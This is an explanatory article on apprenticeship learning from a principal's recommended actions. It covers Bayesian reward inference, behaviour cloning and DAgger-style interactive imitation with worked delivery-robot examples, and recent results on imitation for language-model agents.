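# Apprenticeship learning from a principal's recommended actions

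## Learning what to do by asking a principal

Apprenticeship learning is a family of methods by which an artificial agent (a robot, or a computer program that chooses actions) learns a task from someone who already knows how to do it, without being given a complete statement of the goal. In the older form, the agent studies recordings of an expert at work. In a later form, the agent describes a situation to the *principal*, the person on whose behalf it acts, and asks what action to take. This question is an *action query*, and the principal's answer is a *recommendation*. Researchers also call the principal an expert, operator, mentor, advisor or teacher, and in many experiments a program fills this role.

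Every answer takes some of the principal's time or attention. An agent that asked before every step would save its principal very little work, so it has to choose its questions and eventually stop asking.

Asking a principal what to do is useful because goals are hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, distance from the curb and pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Telling a machine to "drive well" means putting an exact weight on each of these. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not trust themselves to specify the weights. They reported that engineers often adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right. The question "What would you do here?" is much easier,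 because people can usually answer it without knowing their own weights.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in a *state*, which describes everything in the situation that affects what happens next. For a delivery robot, this might be its position, its load and the traffic ahead. The agent takes one of the available *actions*, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *reward function* gives each step a number, the *reward*, which measures how good the step was by the principal's standards. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every state.

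The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its weight. The *value* of a policy in a given state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from following it from there. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Q-values matter more than rewards for interpreting advice, because a sensible principal looks ahead. For example, a principal may recommend turning into a narrow side street, despite disliking the street, because of where it leads.

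*Regret* is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the agent's policy, both measured by the principal's true reward. *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) uses a similar measure, policy loss, which replaces the best policy with the principal's own. The two measures are equal as long as the principal never makes a mistake. An apprentice can outperform a principal who does make mistakes, as Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Policy loss is then negative, while regret cannot fall below zero.

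In most of this work, the agent already knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, and lacks only the reward function. Cohn and colleagues make explicit a further, strong assumption, that the agent also knows what the principal believes about how the world behaves. If the principal recommends a long detour because they have heard that a bridge is closed, an agent built on this assumption cannot consider that explanation. It must attribute the detour either to the principal's values or to a mistake.

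### How the agent interprets an answer

Before asking anything, the agent has a set of candidate reward functions and a probability for each. These probabilities are its *prior*. When an answer arrives, the agent revises them by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability that a principal with that reward function would have given this answer, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The revised probabilities are the *posterior*, and they serve as the prior for the next answer. For a candidate reward function r and a recommendation a in state s:

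P(r | a, s) ∝ P(a | s, r) × P(r)

The first factor on the right requires a model of how principals answer. The usual choice is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which the principal names each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value times a constant β:

P(a | s, r) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b))

The sum is over all actions b available in state s, and the Q-values are calculated assuming r is the true reward function. The principal answers at random when β = 0 and always names the best action in the limit as β goes to infinity. For values in between, the principal sometimes makes errors, but errors that lose more Q-value are less likely.

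The formula depends only on the differences between Q-values, so adding 100 to every action's Q-value in a state changes nothing. Doubling all the rewards, however, has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) note in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rescaling a reward function leaves the best policy unchanged but alters the probabilities of the answers, and therefore the posterior.

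Papers differ on what β represents. Bajgar and colleagues use it to describe how close to optimal the expert's behaviour is. Lopes and colleagues, who call it η, treat it as the agent's confidence in what it has seen. Cohn and colleagues call it α and allow both interpretations, which lead to the same calculation. In a simulated driving task they set it to 40, a high value that still allowed for inconsistent answers, because the program standing in for the principal used approximate Q-values and did not always choose the best action. Bajgar and colleagues assume β is known, which they say is usual in this literature. This assumption is convenient in a simulation but harder to defend when the principal is a real person.

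### Recommendations, demonstrations and reward signals

A *demonstration* records the principal performing all or part of a task, as a sequence of states with the action the principal took in each. An agent that learns from demonstrations cannot choose which states they include, but with action queries it can choose which states to ask about, even, as Cohn and colleagues stress, future states it may never reach. This is most useful in dangerous tasks, since the situations that call for reliable behaviour may be rare in ordinary recordings, as skids are in recordings of careful drivers.

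Demonstrations can be more natural to request, though. Driving involves many small actions per minute, and most people would rather drive a simulator for a while than label unrelated snapshots. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper that preceded their work on guarantees, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats on small grid maps with simulated principals. The agent learned more from one full demonstration than from one answer about one state. But the demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps, and when the agent could ask about as many separate states as a demonstration had steps, it learned more from the separate questions. On the map with only a few kinds of terrain, most of the useful information was in a handful of states, and a single well-chosen question could gather nearly all of it. Which format is better therefore depends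 on how much time and effort each takes from the principal, which experiments with simulated principals can't measure.

A recommendation also differs from a *reward signal*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number scoring an action only after taking it, however bad the action turns out to be. A principal can recommend an action before the agent acts. The recommendation carries less detail, since the agent learns which action the principal favours but not directly how much better it is than the others. Cohn and colleagues had earlier studied questions about rewards themselves, where the answers bear directly on the reward function. They turned to action queries partly because a person would find them more natural to answer, and accepted that the evidence about the reward would be indirect.

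### Origins

Research on inferring goals from behaviour is older than apprenticeship learning. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman studied a version of the problem in control engineering, asking when a given controller is optimal for some objective. In 1998, Stuart Russell proposed *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave the first IRL algorithms, which assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, and named apprenticeship learning as a possible use.

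Abbeel and Ng took up that use four years later. Their agent receives recorded trajectories from an expert and asks no questions. It assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and searches for a policy that performs about as well as the expert's. In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir recast IRL in terms of priors and posteriors. This made questions easier to think about, because the posterior measures the agent's remaining uncertainty about the reward.

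Lopes and colleagues used that measure in 2009. After an initial batch of demonstrations, their agent picks states and asks the expert what to do there, to learn the reward from fewer examples. Bajgar and colleagues credit them with introducing active IRL, "active" meaning that the learner selects its own data. Also in 2009, Sonia Chernova and Manuela Veloso described an agent that had no prior over rewards and no model of the world, and decided only whether to ask about its current state.

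Cohn and colleagues took into account the burden that questions place on the person answering them. They studied a semi-autonomous machine whose human operator could steer it by remote control if necessary. The machine can ask what the operator would do in a given state, but the operator's attention is limited, so it needs to choose useful questions and refrain from asking when the answer would not justify the burden. The 2011 paper covers how to choose questions and leaves the decision of whether to ask to the group's earlier work. In its experiments, a program acted as the operator. For human operators, Cohn and colleagues suggested showing the state as a short simulated video or an annotated picture.

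Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, came to the subject through a different concern, AI control, which means keeping a system's behaviour in line with its users' intentions as it grows more capable. *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* speculates about how to design AI systems that are both safe and efficient, and the website Arbital carried many of its posts. Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* presents the method as a promising route to AI control. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes something close to an action query. The AI system normally acts without interruption, but occasionally, either at random or when a second system flags a possible error, everything pauses. A human overseer then studies the situation and produces an action without seeing the one the AI has chosen. An evaluator program tries to identify which of the two actions came from the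 human, and training rewards the AI for choosing actions that the evaluator cannot distinguish from the overseer's.

Later work has combined the safety motive with the technical research. Bajgar and colleagues start from Russell's three principles for beneficial AI: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. They suggest that learning a reward from a principal's choices is one way to apply these principles.

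### Two senses of "apprenticeship learning"

The term "apprenticeship learning" has never settled on one meaning. Abbeel and Ng defined it as the task of learning from an expert and gave "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstration" as synonyms. They observed that most earlier methods trained a direct mapping from states to the expert's actions, whereas their own uses a reward function. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano nonetheless regards their method as imitation, arguing that the reward function is a technical device for matching the expert and that the resulting agent will never do better than the expert did. The *Elaborations* post on Arbital distinguishes a "liberal" learner, which tries to uncover and pursue the expert's actual goals, from a "conservative" one, which stays close to what the expert does.

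Recent papers also differ in what they mean by apprenticeship learning. For Bajgar and colleagues, it means inferring a posterior over rewards and then choosing a policy that does well under it. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) uses "the apprenticeship learning formalism" for a worst-case problem. It starts from a class of cost functions (rewards with the sign reversed) that contains the expert's true one, and looks for the policy that compares best with the expert's under the cost function least favourable to that policy. This problem falls somewhere between Christiano's two types.

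Here *apprenticeship learning* covers the whole field. *Copying* means learning a policy that predicts the principal's actions, without modeling why the principal chose them. *Reward inference* means working out which reward function would explain the actions and then planning for it, or IRL followed by planning. If the principal tells both kinds of agent to take the fast road at one junction, the agent that copies learns something about that junction and others like it, while the agent that infers rewards learns something about how much the principal cares about speed, and can apply it in a town where nobody has ever given it advice.

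### A robot with two roads

For example, a delivery robot has to choose between a fast road that runs past houses and a slow road. It does not know whether its owner values speed (hypothesis A) or quiet (hypothesis B).

| Hypothesis | Prior | Fast road | Slow road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the owner values speed | 0.5 | 10 | 6 |
| B: the owner values quiet | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |

The trip ends after this one decision, so discounting has no effect and the figures in the table are both rewards and Q-values. If the robot does not ask, the expected value of the fast road is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. The slow road is worth 6 under either hypothesis. The robot therefore has no reason to prefer either road, although each is the wrong choice under one hypothesis.

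The owner knows which hypothesis is true, and the robot can ask which road to take. Any penalty for asking is in the same units as the table. The owner answers according to the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 0.5, so they usually name the road that suits them better but occasionally name the other.

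## Copying the recommended actions

To copy its owner, the delivery robot records which road the owner named at each junction. At a new junction, it takes the road the owner named at the most similar recorded junctions. It needs no reward table or prior.

### Behaviour cloning

The basic form of copying is *behaviour cloning*. The agent treats each state and recommended action as a labelled example, with the state as the input and the action as the label. It searches a set of candidate policies, called the *policy class*, for the one that best predicts the recommendations. The class might contain weighted sums of a state's features, or every setting of a large neural network's weights. Engineers have used imitation to steer experimental cars since the late 1980s. Foster, Block and Misra note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that ordinary language-model training has the same form,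 with the text so far as the state and the next piece of text as the action.

Which policy predicts best depends on how errors are measured. Suppose the robot asks about the same junction ten times, and the owner says "fast" nine times and "slow" once. If the robot counts disagreements, the best policy takes the fast road every time. The more common measure is the *log loss*, which adds log(1/p) for each recommendation, where p is the probability the policy gave to the recommended action. A policy that takes the fast road with probability p has a total loss of 9·log(1/p) + log(1/(1 − p)), which is smallest at p = 0.9. This policy reproduces the owner's answers in their observed proportions, including any mistakes.

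If the owner values speed, the fast road's Q-value is 4 higher than the other road's, and with β = 0.5 the Boltzmann formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%, that the owner names the fast road. A robot that copied the owner's answers at the same frequencies, slips included, would earn about 9.5 per trip on average, while always taking the fast road would earn 10.

### How small errors compound

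On a trip with only one decision, a mistake can't lead to more mistakes. But if the owner sends the robot on a round of 100 junctions, and the cloned policy takes a wrong turn 1% of the time at junctions on the owner's usual route, the robot has a 63% chance of taking at least one wrong turn. How much a wrong turn matters depends on what the robot does next.

If the robot always gets back on course at the following junction, each wrong turn loses one step, and the expected loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1 step. But a wrong turn might take it into a district its recommendations don't cover, where it wanders until the round ends. The probability that it is lost at step t is then 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and summing this over the 100 steps gives an expected loss of about 37 steps.

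The slip rate is the same in both cases. The problem arises because the robot learned from the owner's route, and the owner never goes where the robot's mistakes take it. Statisticians call this mismatch between the situations in training and those in use *covariate shift*. When slips are rare and permanent, the loss grows roughly with the square of the task's length. At a slip rate of 0.1%, the robot loses about 5 steps in a round of 100 and about 19 in a round of 200.

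*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general worst case, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy errs in the states the principal visits, and let each of T steps cost between 0 and 1. The agent's total cost then exceeds the principal's by at most T²ε. For the 100-junction round with a 1% slip rate, this bound is 100, the whole trip, which is much higher than the 37 steps above. On some tasks, however, a cloned policy's extra cost does grow with T².

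### DAgger: asking about the states the agent reaches

More recordings of the owner's usual route won't teach the robot how to get back to it. Ross and colleagues proposed collecting recommendations in the places where the agent actually ends up. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. The principal performs the task, and the agent fits a first policy to the recorded actions.
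2. The agent performs the task with its current policy and records every state it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. The principal names the action to take in each of these states.
4. The agent adds the new examples to all the old ones and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. The agent repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then keeps whichever policy did best in a validation test.

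In the second round, the robot takes its wrong turn, the owner says how to get back from the unfamiliar district, and the next policy includes a way home. The principal can also take control for a random share of the steps while the agent collects states. This helps early on, because a poor policy spends much of its time in states that a better policy would never enter. The guarantee holds only if the principal's average share of control shrinks towards zero over the rounds.

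The guarantee replaces T²ε with μTε, plus a term that does not grow with T. ε is the lowest average error rate of any policy in the class over the states the agent visited during training. The constant μ (Ross and colleagues write u) measures *recoverability*, the most that one wrong action can reduce performance on the task if the principal takes over immediately afterwards and acts to the end.

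The proof starts with a trip that the principal drives from beginning to end, then lets the agent take the first step, then the first two, and so on until the agent drives the whole trip. Giving the agent one more step adds no loss if the agent and the principal would choose the same action, and at most μ if they would not. The probability that they differ averages ε over the T steps, so the total loss is at most μTε.

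If the owner could get back on course from any wrong turn in one step, μ is 1, and at a 1% error rate the bound for the round is 1 step. If the robot has driven into a canal and even the owner could not recover, μ is as large as 100 and the bound is no better than the one for cloning. μ depends on the task and the principal's skill, and more answers from the principal will not reduce it. DAgger helps most where the agent can easily correct its mistakes once someone has shown it how.

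Ross and colleagues tried the algorithm on two video games. In *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, a human player supplied the correct steering for each image, and a simple linear controller had to learn to drive on a track that floats in space. The cloned controller kept driving the kart off the track, and more training laps did not help, because the player's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method that randomly mixes several policies, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds, and never after 15.

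In *Super Mario Bros.*, the principal was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the cloned controller had no examples of what to do right next to one, and Mario often got stuck there. DAgger put Mario in that position during training and recorded the actions the planner recommended. After 20 rounds, Mario travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250.

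This required many labels. Each round of the kart experiment used about 1,000 labelled images, so the controller that never fell needed around 15,000, all for one track. The Mario experiment used 5,000 per round, or 100,000 in total, which is more than a person could reasonably be asked to provide, though a program could. DAgger in this form requires a label for every state the agent visits, although later methods skip states where the agent can already predict the label.

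### When asking does no better than watching

For more than a decade, the gap between T² and T was the main theoretical argument for interactive methods. Foster and colleagues showed that much of it came from how earlier researchers had measured and analysed cloning. They count cost in whole trajectories. Let n be the number of demonstrations, R the largest total reward a single run can earn, and |Π| the number of policies in the class. If the principal always gives the same answer in the same state, and the class contains the principal's policy, then cloning with the log loss falls short of the principal by at most

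8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The length of the task does not appear separately. If each of T steps can earn up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows linearly with length, as it does for DAgger when mistakes are easy to recover from.

This is consistent with the example of the robot that loses 37 steps, because that example fixes the slip rate at 1% per junction, whereas Foster and colleagues ask how low the slip rate will be after n demonstrations. They consider the probability that the agent departs from the principal's choices anywhere in a run. Until the first departure, the two pass through the same states, so this probability is the same whether we measure it on the agent's runs or the principal's. Demonstrations are therefore enough to estimate it, even though they contain no mistakes. Whatever happens after a departure, the agent loses at most R.

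Log loss suits this because adding the logarithms of the probabilities over the steps of a run is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The policy with the lowest total loss is therefore the one under which the complete recorded runs were most likely. As n grows, the bound on the chance of any departure falls in proportion to 1/n, however long the runs are. Longer runs contain more labels, which lowers the slip rate per step enough to offset the extra steps.

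Foster and colleagues also proved that asking cannot improve on this in general. They built a task with two states, two actions and two possible policies, in which μ is only 1. Any algorithm that receives n labelled runs, whether it watches or asks, loses at least a constant times T/n on some version of the task.

The result has conditions that real tasks will often break. The agent must use essentially the same rule throughout the run, as nearly all practical systems do. If it learns a separate rule for every time step, log|Π| grows with T, cloning returns to quadratic growth, and DAgger regains its advantage. Some policy in the class must also match the principal exactly. When none does, the bound can again depend on the length of the task, under some measures of the mismatch. Foster and colleagues leave open how much asking helps in that situation, which is probably the usual one when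 the principal is a person and the agent is a small model.

Another requirement is that the principal answer consistently, which the Boltzmann-rational owner does not do. For principals like this, the guaranteed loss generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. Asking the principal doesn't remove that penalty either.

Experiments agreed with the theory where its conditions held. Foster and colleagues trained agents to imitate a neural network that controlled a simulated walking figure, and another that played the Atari game *Beamrider*. When rewards were rescaled to make long and short runs comparable, imitation was not noticeably worse on longer runs. In a third task, closing sequences of brackets in the right order, imitation got worse with length because longer sequences required a more complicated expert, whose policy was harder to learn.

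Foster and colleagues also describe tasks in which asking the principal helps enormously. In one, the principal's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but anyone can correct a wrong first action at the second step. An agent that clones must learn the whole pattern, while one that uses DAgger needs to learn only the correction. In another, an agent could learn the principal's whole policy almost at once by asking in a particular state, but the principal never visits that state, and neither cloning nor ordinary DAgger would lead the agent there. Although Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived, the second is a good argument for letting an agent choose where to ask instead of asking wherever it happens to be.

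### Paying for each answer

Counting whole trajectories treats a run of 1,000 labelled states as no more work for the principal than a run of ten. That makes sense for recordings of a principal who was doing the task anyway. For a principal who answers questions, the natural unit is a single answer. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, found that counting answers changes the comparison.

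Their algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks one question per run. The agent performs the task from start to finish with its current policy, picks one of the visited states at random, asks the principal what to do there, and updates its policy at once. When training ends, it has a collection of policies, one from each round, and it chooses among them at random at the start of each new run. With B policies in the class and N answers, the agent falls short of the principal by at most

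μT · (log B + 2·log(1/δ)) / N

with probability at least 1 − δ. Like the main result for cloning, this assumes a principal whose answers never vary and a class that contains the principal's policy.

Suppose each step can earn up to 1 and mistakes are easy to correct, so that R = T and μ = 1. Apart from constants, N single answers then give the same guarantee as N complete demonstrations, each containing T recommendations. This is consistent with the lower bound of Foster and colleagues because STAGGER still needs N runs, but the principal labels only one state in each run instead of all of them. Li and Zhang attribute this saving to more frequent updates. An agent that updates after every answer can run a better policy to reach the next state it asks about, while an agent that waits for T labels on one run collects them all under the same outdated policy.

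Answering a request usually takes the principal more effort than recording one step, because the principal has to stop and take in an unfamiliar situation. Let C be the number of recorded steps that take as much effort as one answer. With the effort needed for N answers, the principal could instead record CN steps, or CN/T demonstrations, and cloning from these would give a loss of order RT·log B/(CN). STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ.

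On the 100-junction round, R is 100. If the owner could recover from any wrong turn in one step, the ratio R/μ is 100, and an answer could be worth buying even if it cost as much as dozens of recorded steps. If recovery could take ten steps, the threshold falls to about 10. If recovery is impossible, the threshold falls to 1, and asking has no advantage because Li and Zhang assume that an answer costs at least as much as a recorded step. These thresholds come from comparing two worst-case guarantees, so they are only a rough guide to performance on a particular task.

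Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated bodies that learn to move (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D) from the MuJoCo control benchmarks, with 1,000 steps per run. The principal was a neural network they had already trained. When an answer was assumed to take as much effort as a recorded step, STAGGER learned faster and more reliably than cloning, and on several tasks it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The advantage was smaller on Ant and Hopper, the easier tasks. All four tasks have continuous actions, which the theorem does not cover.

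They also tried WARM-STAGGER, in which the agent first clones some recorded demonstrations and then starts asking questions. When an answer cost twice as much as a recorded step, this mixture did better than recordings or questions alone on all four tasks, provided a suitable share of the budget went to recordings. Li and Zhang set these costs themselves, so comparing them with R/μ in practice would require measuring what a human principal's answers cost.

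Mixing recordings with questions can help because an untrained agent asks poor questions. Li and Zhang give the example of an agent driving along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal. Sometimes the agent drifts onto a safe slope, where a wrong action takes it to a rest area. The principal knows how to leave the rest area but never enters it, so an agent that only clones the principal doesn't learn the way out. An agent that only asks keeps falling off the cliff before it can explore much else. If the agent can also learn from recordings that cover the edge, it survives long enough to reach the rest area, where a single answer from the principal shows it how to leave.

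Li and Zhang's analysis counts only labels, not runs, so it includes no penalty for falling off the cliff during training. That is reasonable for a simulator. But STAGGER performs a complete run with an unfinished policy for every label it collects, and for a real delivery robot each run would be a trip through the owner's neighbourhood.

### Copying a stronger language model

Developers now train many language-model agents by cloning. These agents work on a task over many turns, calling software tools and reading the results. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the agent (the student) to reproduce the turns that a stronger model (the expert) took. Chen and Yuille (2026) object in *Agentic-DPO* that this shows the student only what the expert did, without contrasting it with the mistake the student would have made. At each recorded state, their method samples four actions from the student, discards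 any that are equivalent to the expert's, and trains the student to prefer the expert's action to the most likely of the rest. On τ-bench retail, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated shop customers, the method raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate from 21.7% to 41.4%.

The method has the advantage of needing no further answers from the expert. However, it treats any action that differs from the expert's as a mistake, so it would penalize the right choice wherever the expert was wrong. It also teaches the student only about states the expert visited, so it doesn't address the problem that DAgger was designed to solve.

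Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, do address it. Their agents fix reported problems in real software projects by searching the files, editing the code and submitting a patch, with a limit of 100 interactions. An early error, such as settling on the wrong file, can spoil every later step.

The principal in this study is a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. It attempted each of the 2,338 training tasks once, and 684 of its patches (about 29%) passed the tests. Because the study defines success as passing tests, its results show how well one model can learn another's skill by copying, but they are not evidence about learning what a person values.

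At each turn, the method randomly selects either the teacher's action or the student's to carry out, and the teacher supplies a label either way. Li and colleagues trained student models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters over five rounds of 512 tasks each. The teacher took every turn in the first round, 80% of turns in the second and 60% in the remaining three. In a variant, the student takes the opening turns and the teacher completes the task.

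They compared these methods with three others. The first was supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's 684 successful runs. The second was *on-policy distillation*, in which the student acts alone and learns from the probabilities the teacher would have given to the student's words. The third was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the student learns only from whether its patches pass the tests. The table gives the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 software problems, of which 466 would run in their set-up.

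| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger with mixed turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger scored highest at both student sizes, but it led on-policy distillation by less than four percentage points. With 466 tasks, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the order of these two methods is uncertain. On 100 tasks held back from the training collection, DAgger led distillation by one task for the smaller student and three for the larger. GRPO's weak result is also hard to interpret, because it trained on a different and much smaller set of 293 tasks.

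The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more convincing because Li and colleagues also compared the methods on equal amounts of training data. The figures in the table could reflect the larger number of runs that DAgger collected. In the equal-data comparison, which used the smaller student and 100 of the benchmark tasks, fine-tuning peaked at 20% and then slipped to 19%, while DAgger kept improving to 26%.

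They then tested directly for covariate shift by letting the student work alone and measuring how far its word probabilities diverged from the teacher's in the situations it reached. Under supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. Further training on situations the teacher had reached was making the student less like the teacher in those it reached itself. With DAgger, the divergence dropped to about 0.10 and stayed there.

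Unlike the original algorithm, this version trains the student on each new batch in turn instead of refitting it to all the data collected so far. The teacher's share of the turns also never falls below 60%, so the student never trains on runs that are entirely its own. The guarantee proved by Ross and colleagues requires that share to shrink towards zero, so it does not cover the improvement here, which is an experimental finding. The improvement also relied on a teacher that could label every turn of up to 2,560 runs, far more than a human principal could be expected to label.

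## Inferring the reward behind the recommendations

Copying leaves out why the owner prefers the fast road, while reward inference tries to work it out from the same answers.

### From behaviour to reward

Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* restates Russell's 1998 definition of the problem. Given measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its environment, the task is to find the reward function the agent is optimising. In a Markov decision process, this means inferring the reward from the principal's policy and the transition probabilities.

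Ng and Russell began with the easiest version, in which the learner knows the principal's whole policy and the policy is optimal. Let R be a list of rewards, one for each state. Relabel the actions so that the principal's choice in every state has the name 1. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities for that choice and Pₐ the table for some other action a. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their test for whether R explains the policy. For every other action a,

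(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state when the agent follows the principal's policy from there. Multiplying it by P₁ gives the average value of the next state after the principal's choice, and multiplying it by Pₐ gives the average after action a. The inequality therefore requires the average after the principal's choice to be at least as high as the average after any other action.

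A reward that is the same in every state, whether zero or 7, passes this test for any policy, because every state then has the same value. Such rewards are *degenerate*, meaning they explain all behaviour equally well and give the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell with noticing the problem first.

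*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* considers the rewards under which the observed policy is optimal and chooses one that gives that policy the largest advantage over worse ones. The method caps the size of the rewards, since otherwise multiplying them all by 1,000 would widen the gap without changing which policy is best. It also penalises their total size, which leaves most states with a reward of zero. Standard linear programming can solve the resulting problem efficiently. But the observed behaviour does not justify assuming a wide gap, so the method treats an owner who only slightly prefers the fast road as if the preference were strong.

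*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) warns that, in practice, a solver may still return a degenerate, constant reward, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties. Its remedy is to add constraints, then choose the reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a baseline policy that the designer knows or assumes to be much worse. For the delivery robot, the baseline might be to toss a coin at each junction.

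### What behaviour leaves open

Many rewards remain possible even after constant rewards are ruled out. Suppose the owner never makes a mistake and always names the fast road. The robot learns that the fast road is better, but rewards of 10 and 6 explain this just as well as 7 and 6, or 100 and 6. Researchers call the set of all rewards that would make the principal's policy optimal the *feasible set*. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), an agent that knows the policy exactly still cannot tell which reward in this set is the true one, and it cannot estimate the set efficiently when there are very many states.

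Another ambiguity arises when the principal plans ahead. If the owner always sends the robot down a certain side street, the street may be pleasant or it may lead somewhere useful. Both explanations can fit equally well on one map, but a second map where the street leads somewhere else could distinguish them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that watching a principal pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity if the principal's choices are somewhat random in a particular way.

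Randomness in the answers can be informative. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the odds of "fast" against "slow" are exp(β × the difference in Q-value). If an owner with β = 0.5 names the fast road 88% of the time, its Q-value must be about 4 higher than the slow road's, whereas a perfect owner's answers would reveal only that it was higher. Bajgar and colleagues note that assuming a perfectly optimal expert makes the reward harder to identify. Even a Boltzmann-rational owner's answers reveal only the difference, not what either road is worth. The ambiguity is harder if the agent doesn't know how the principal errs, because it can then explain an odd answer by either an odd reward or an odd kind of error.

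An agent often doesn't need to identify the true reward exactly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that if the aim is an optimal policy, any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is sufficient. Abbeel and Ng based an algorithm on a similar idea in 2004.

### Matching the principal without knowing the weights

Abbeel and Ng write their weighted sum of features as R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w holds the unknown weights. For any policy π, they define the *feature expectations*

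μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)]

The vector μ(π) contains the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect to collect under policy π. The policy's value is then w·μ(π).

The useful consequence is that two policies with nearly the same feature expectations have nearly the same value whatever the weights are. If μ(π) is within a distance ε of the principal's feature expectations μ_E, and w has length at most 1, then

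|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ε

The agent can therefore do about as well as the principal by collecting the same features in the same amounts. Their algorithm finds a way to do this in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the principal beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t.
3. If t is no more than ε, stop.
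4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward with those weights.
5. Calculate the new policy's feature expectations, add the policy to the collection, and go back to step 2.

Step 2, the inverse reinforcement learning step, is a guess at what the principal cares about and the earlier policies failed to deliver. The same calculation finds the boundary in a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting examples into two classes. On Arbital, Christiano therefore interprets the "reward" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner.

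The delivery robot's case can be worked through with two features, "took the fast road" and "took the slow road". If the owner values speed but sometimes slips, and so takes the fast road on 88% of trips, the owner's feature expectations are (0.88, 0.12). If the robot starts with a policy of always taking the slow road, its feature expectations are (0, 1). The weights that best separate these two points reward the fast road and penalise the slow one. Under those weights, the best policy is always to take the fast road, which gives (1, 0). The owner's feature expectations lie on the straight line between those of the robot's two policies, so no weights favour the owner over both, and the loop stops with a margin of zero.

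The algorithm produces a collection of policies, which Abbeel and Ng suggest using in one of two ways. The designer can pick one after inspecting at most one more policy than there are features. Or the agent can choose a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average features as close as possible to the principal's. In this example, the agent would then take the fast road on 88% of trips, copying the principal's slips as a clone would. A designer who knew that speed mattered would pick the policy that always takes the fast road.

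For every reward in the class, meaning any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, the random mixture's value is guaranteed to be at least the principal's minus ε. The algorithm may never find the true weights. The last weights it calculates distinguish the principal from a particular set of inferior policies, and different starting policies could have produced different weights.

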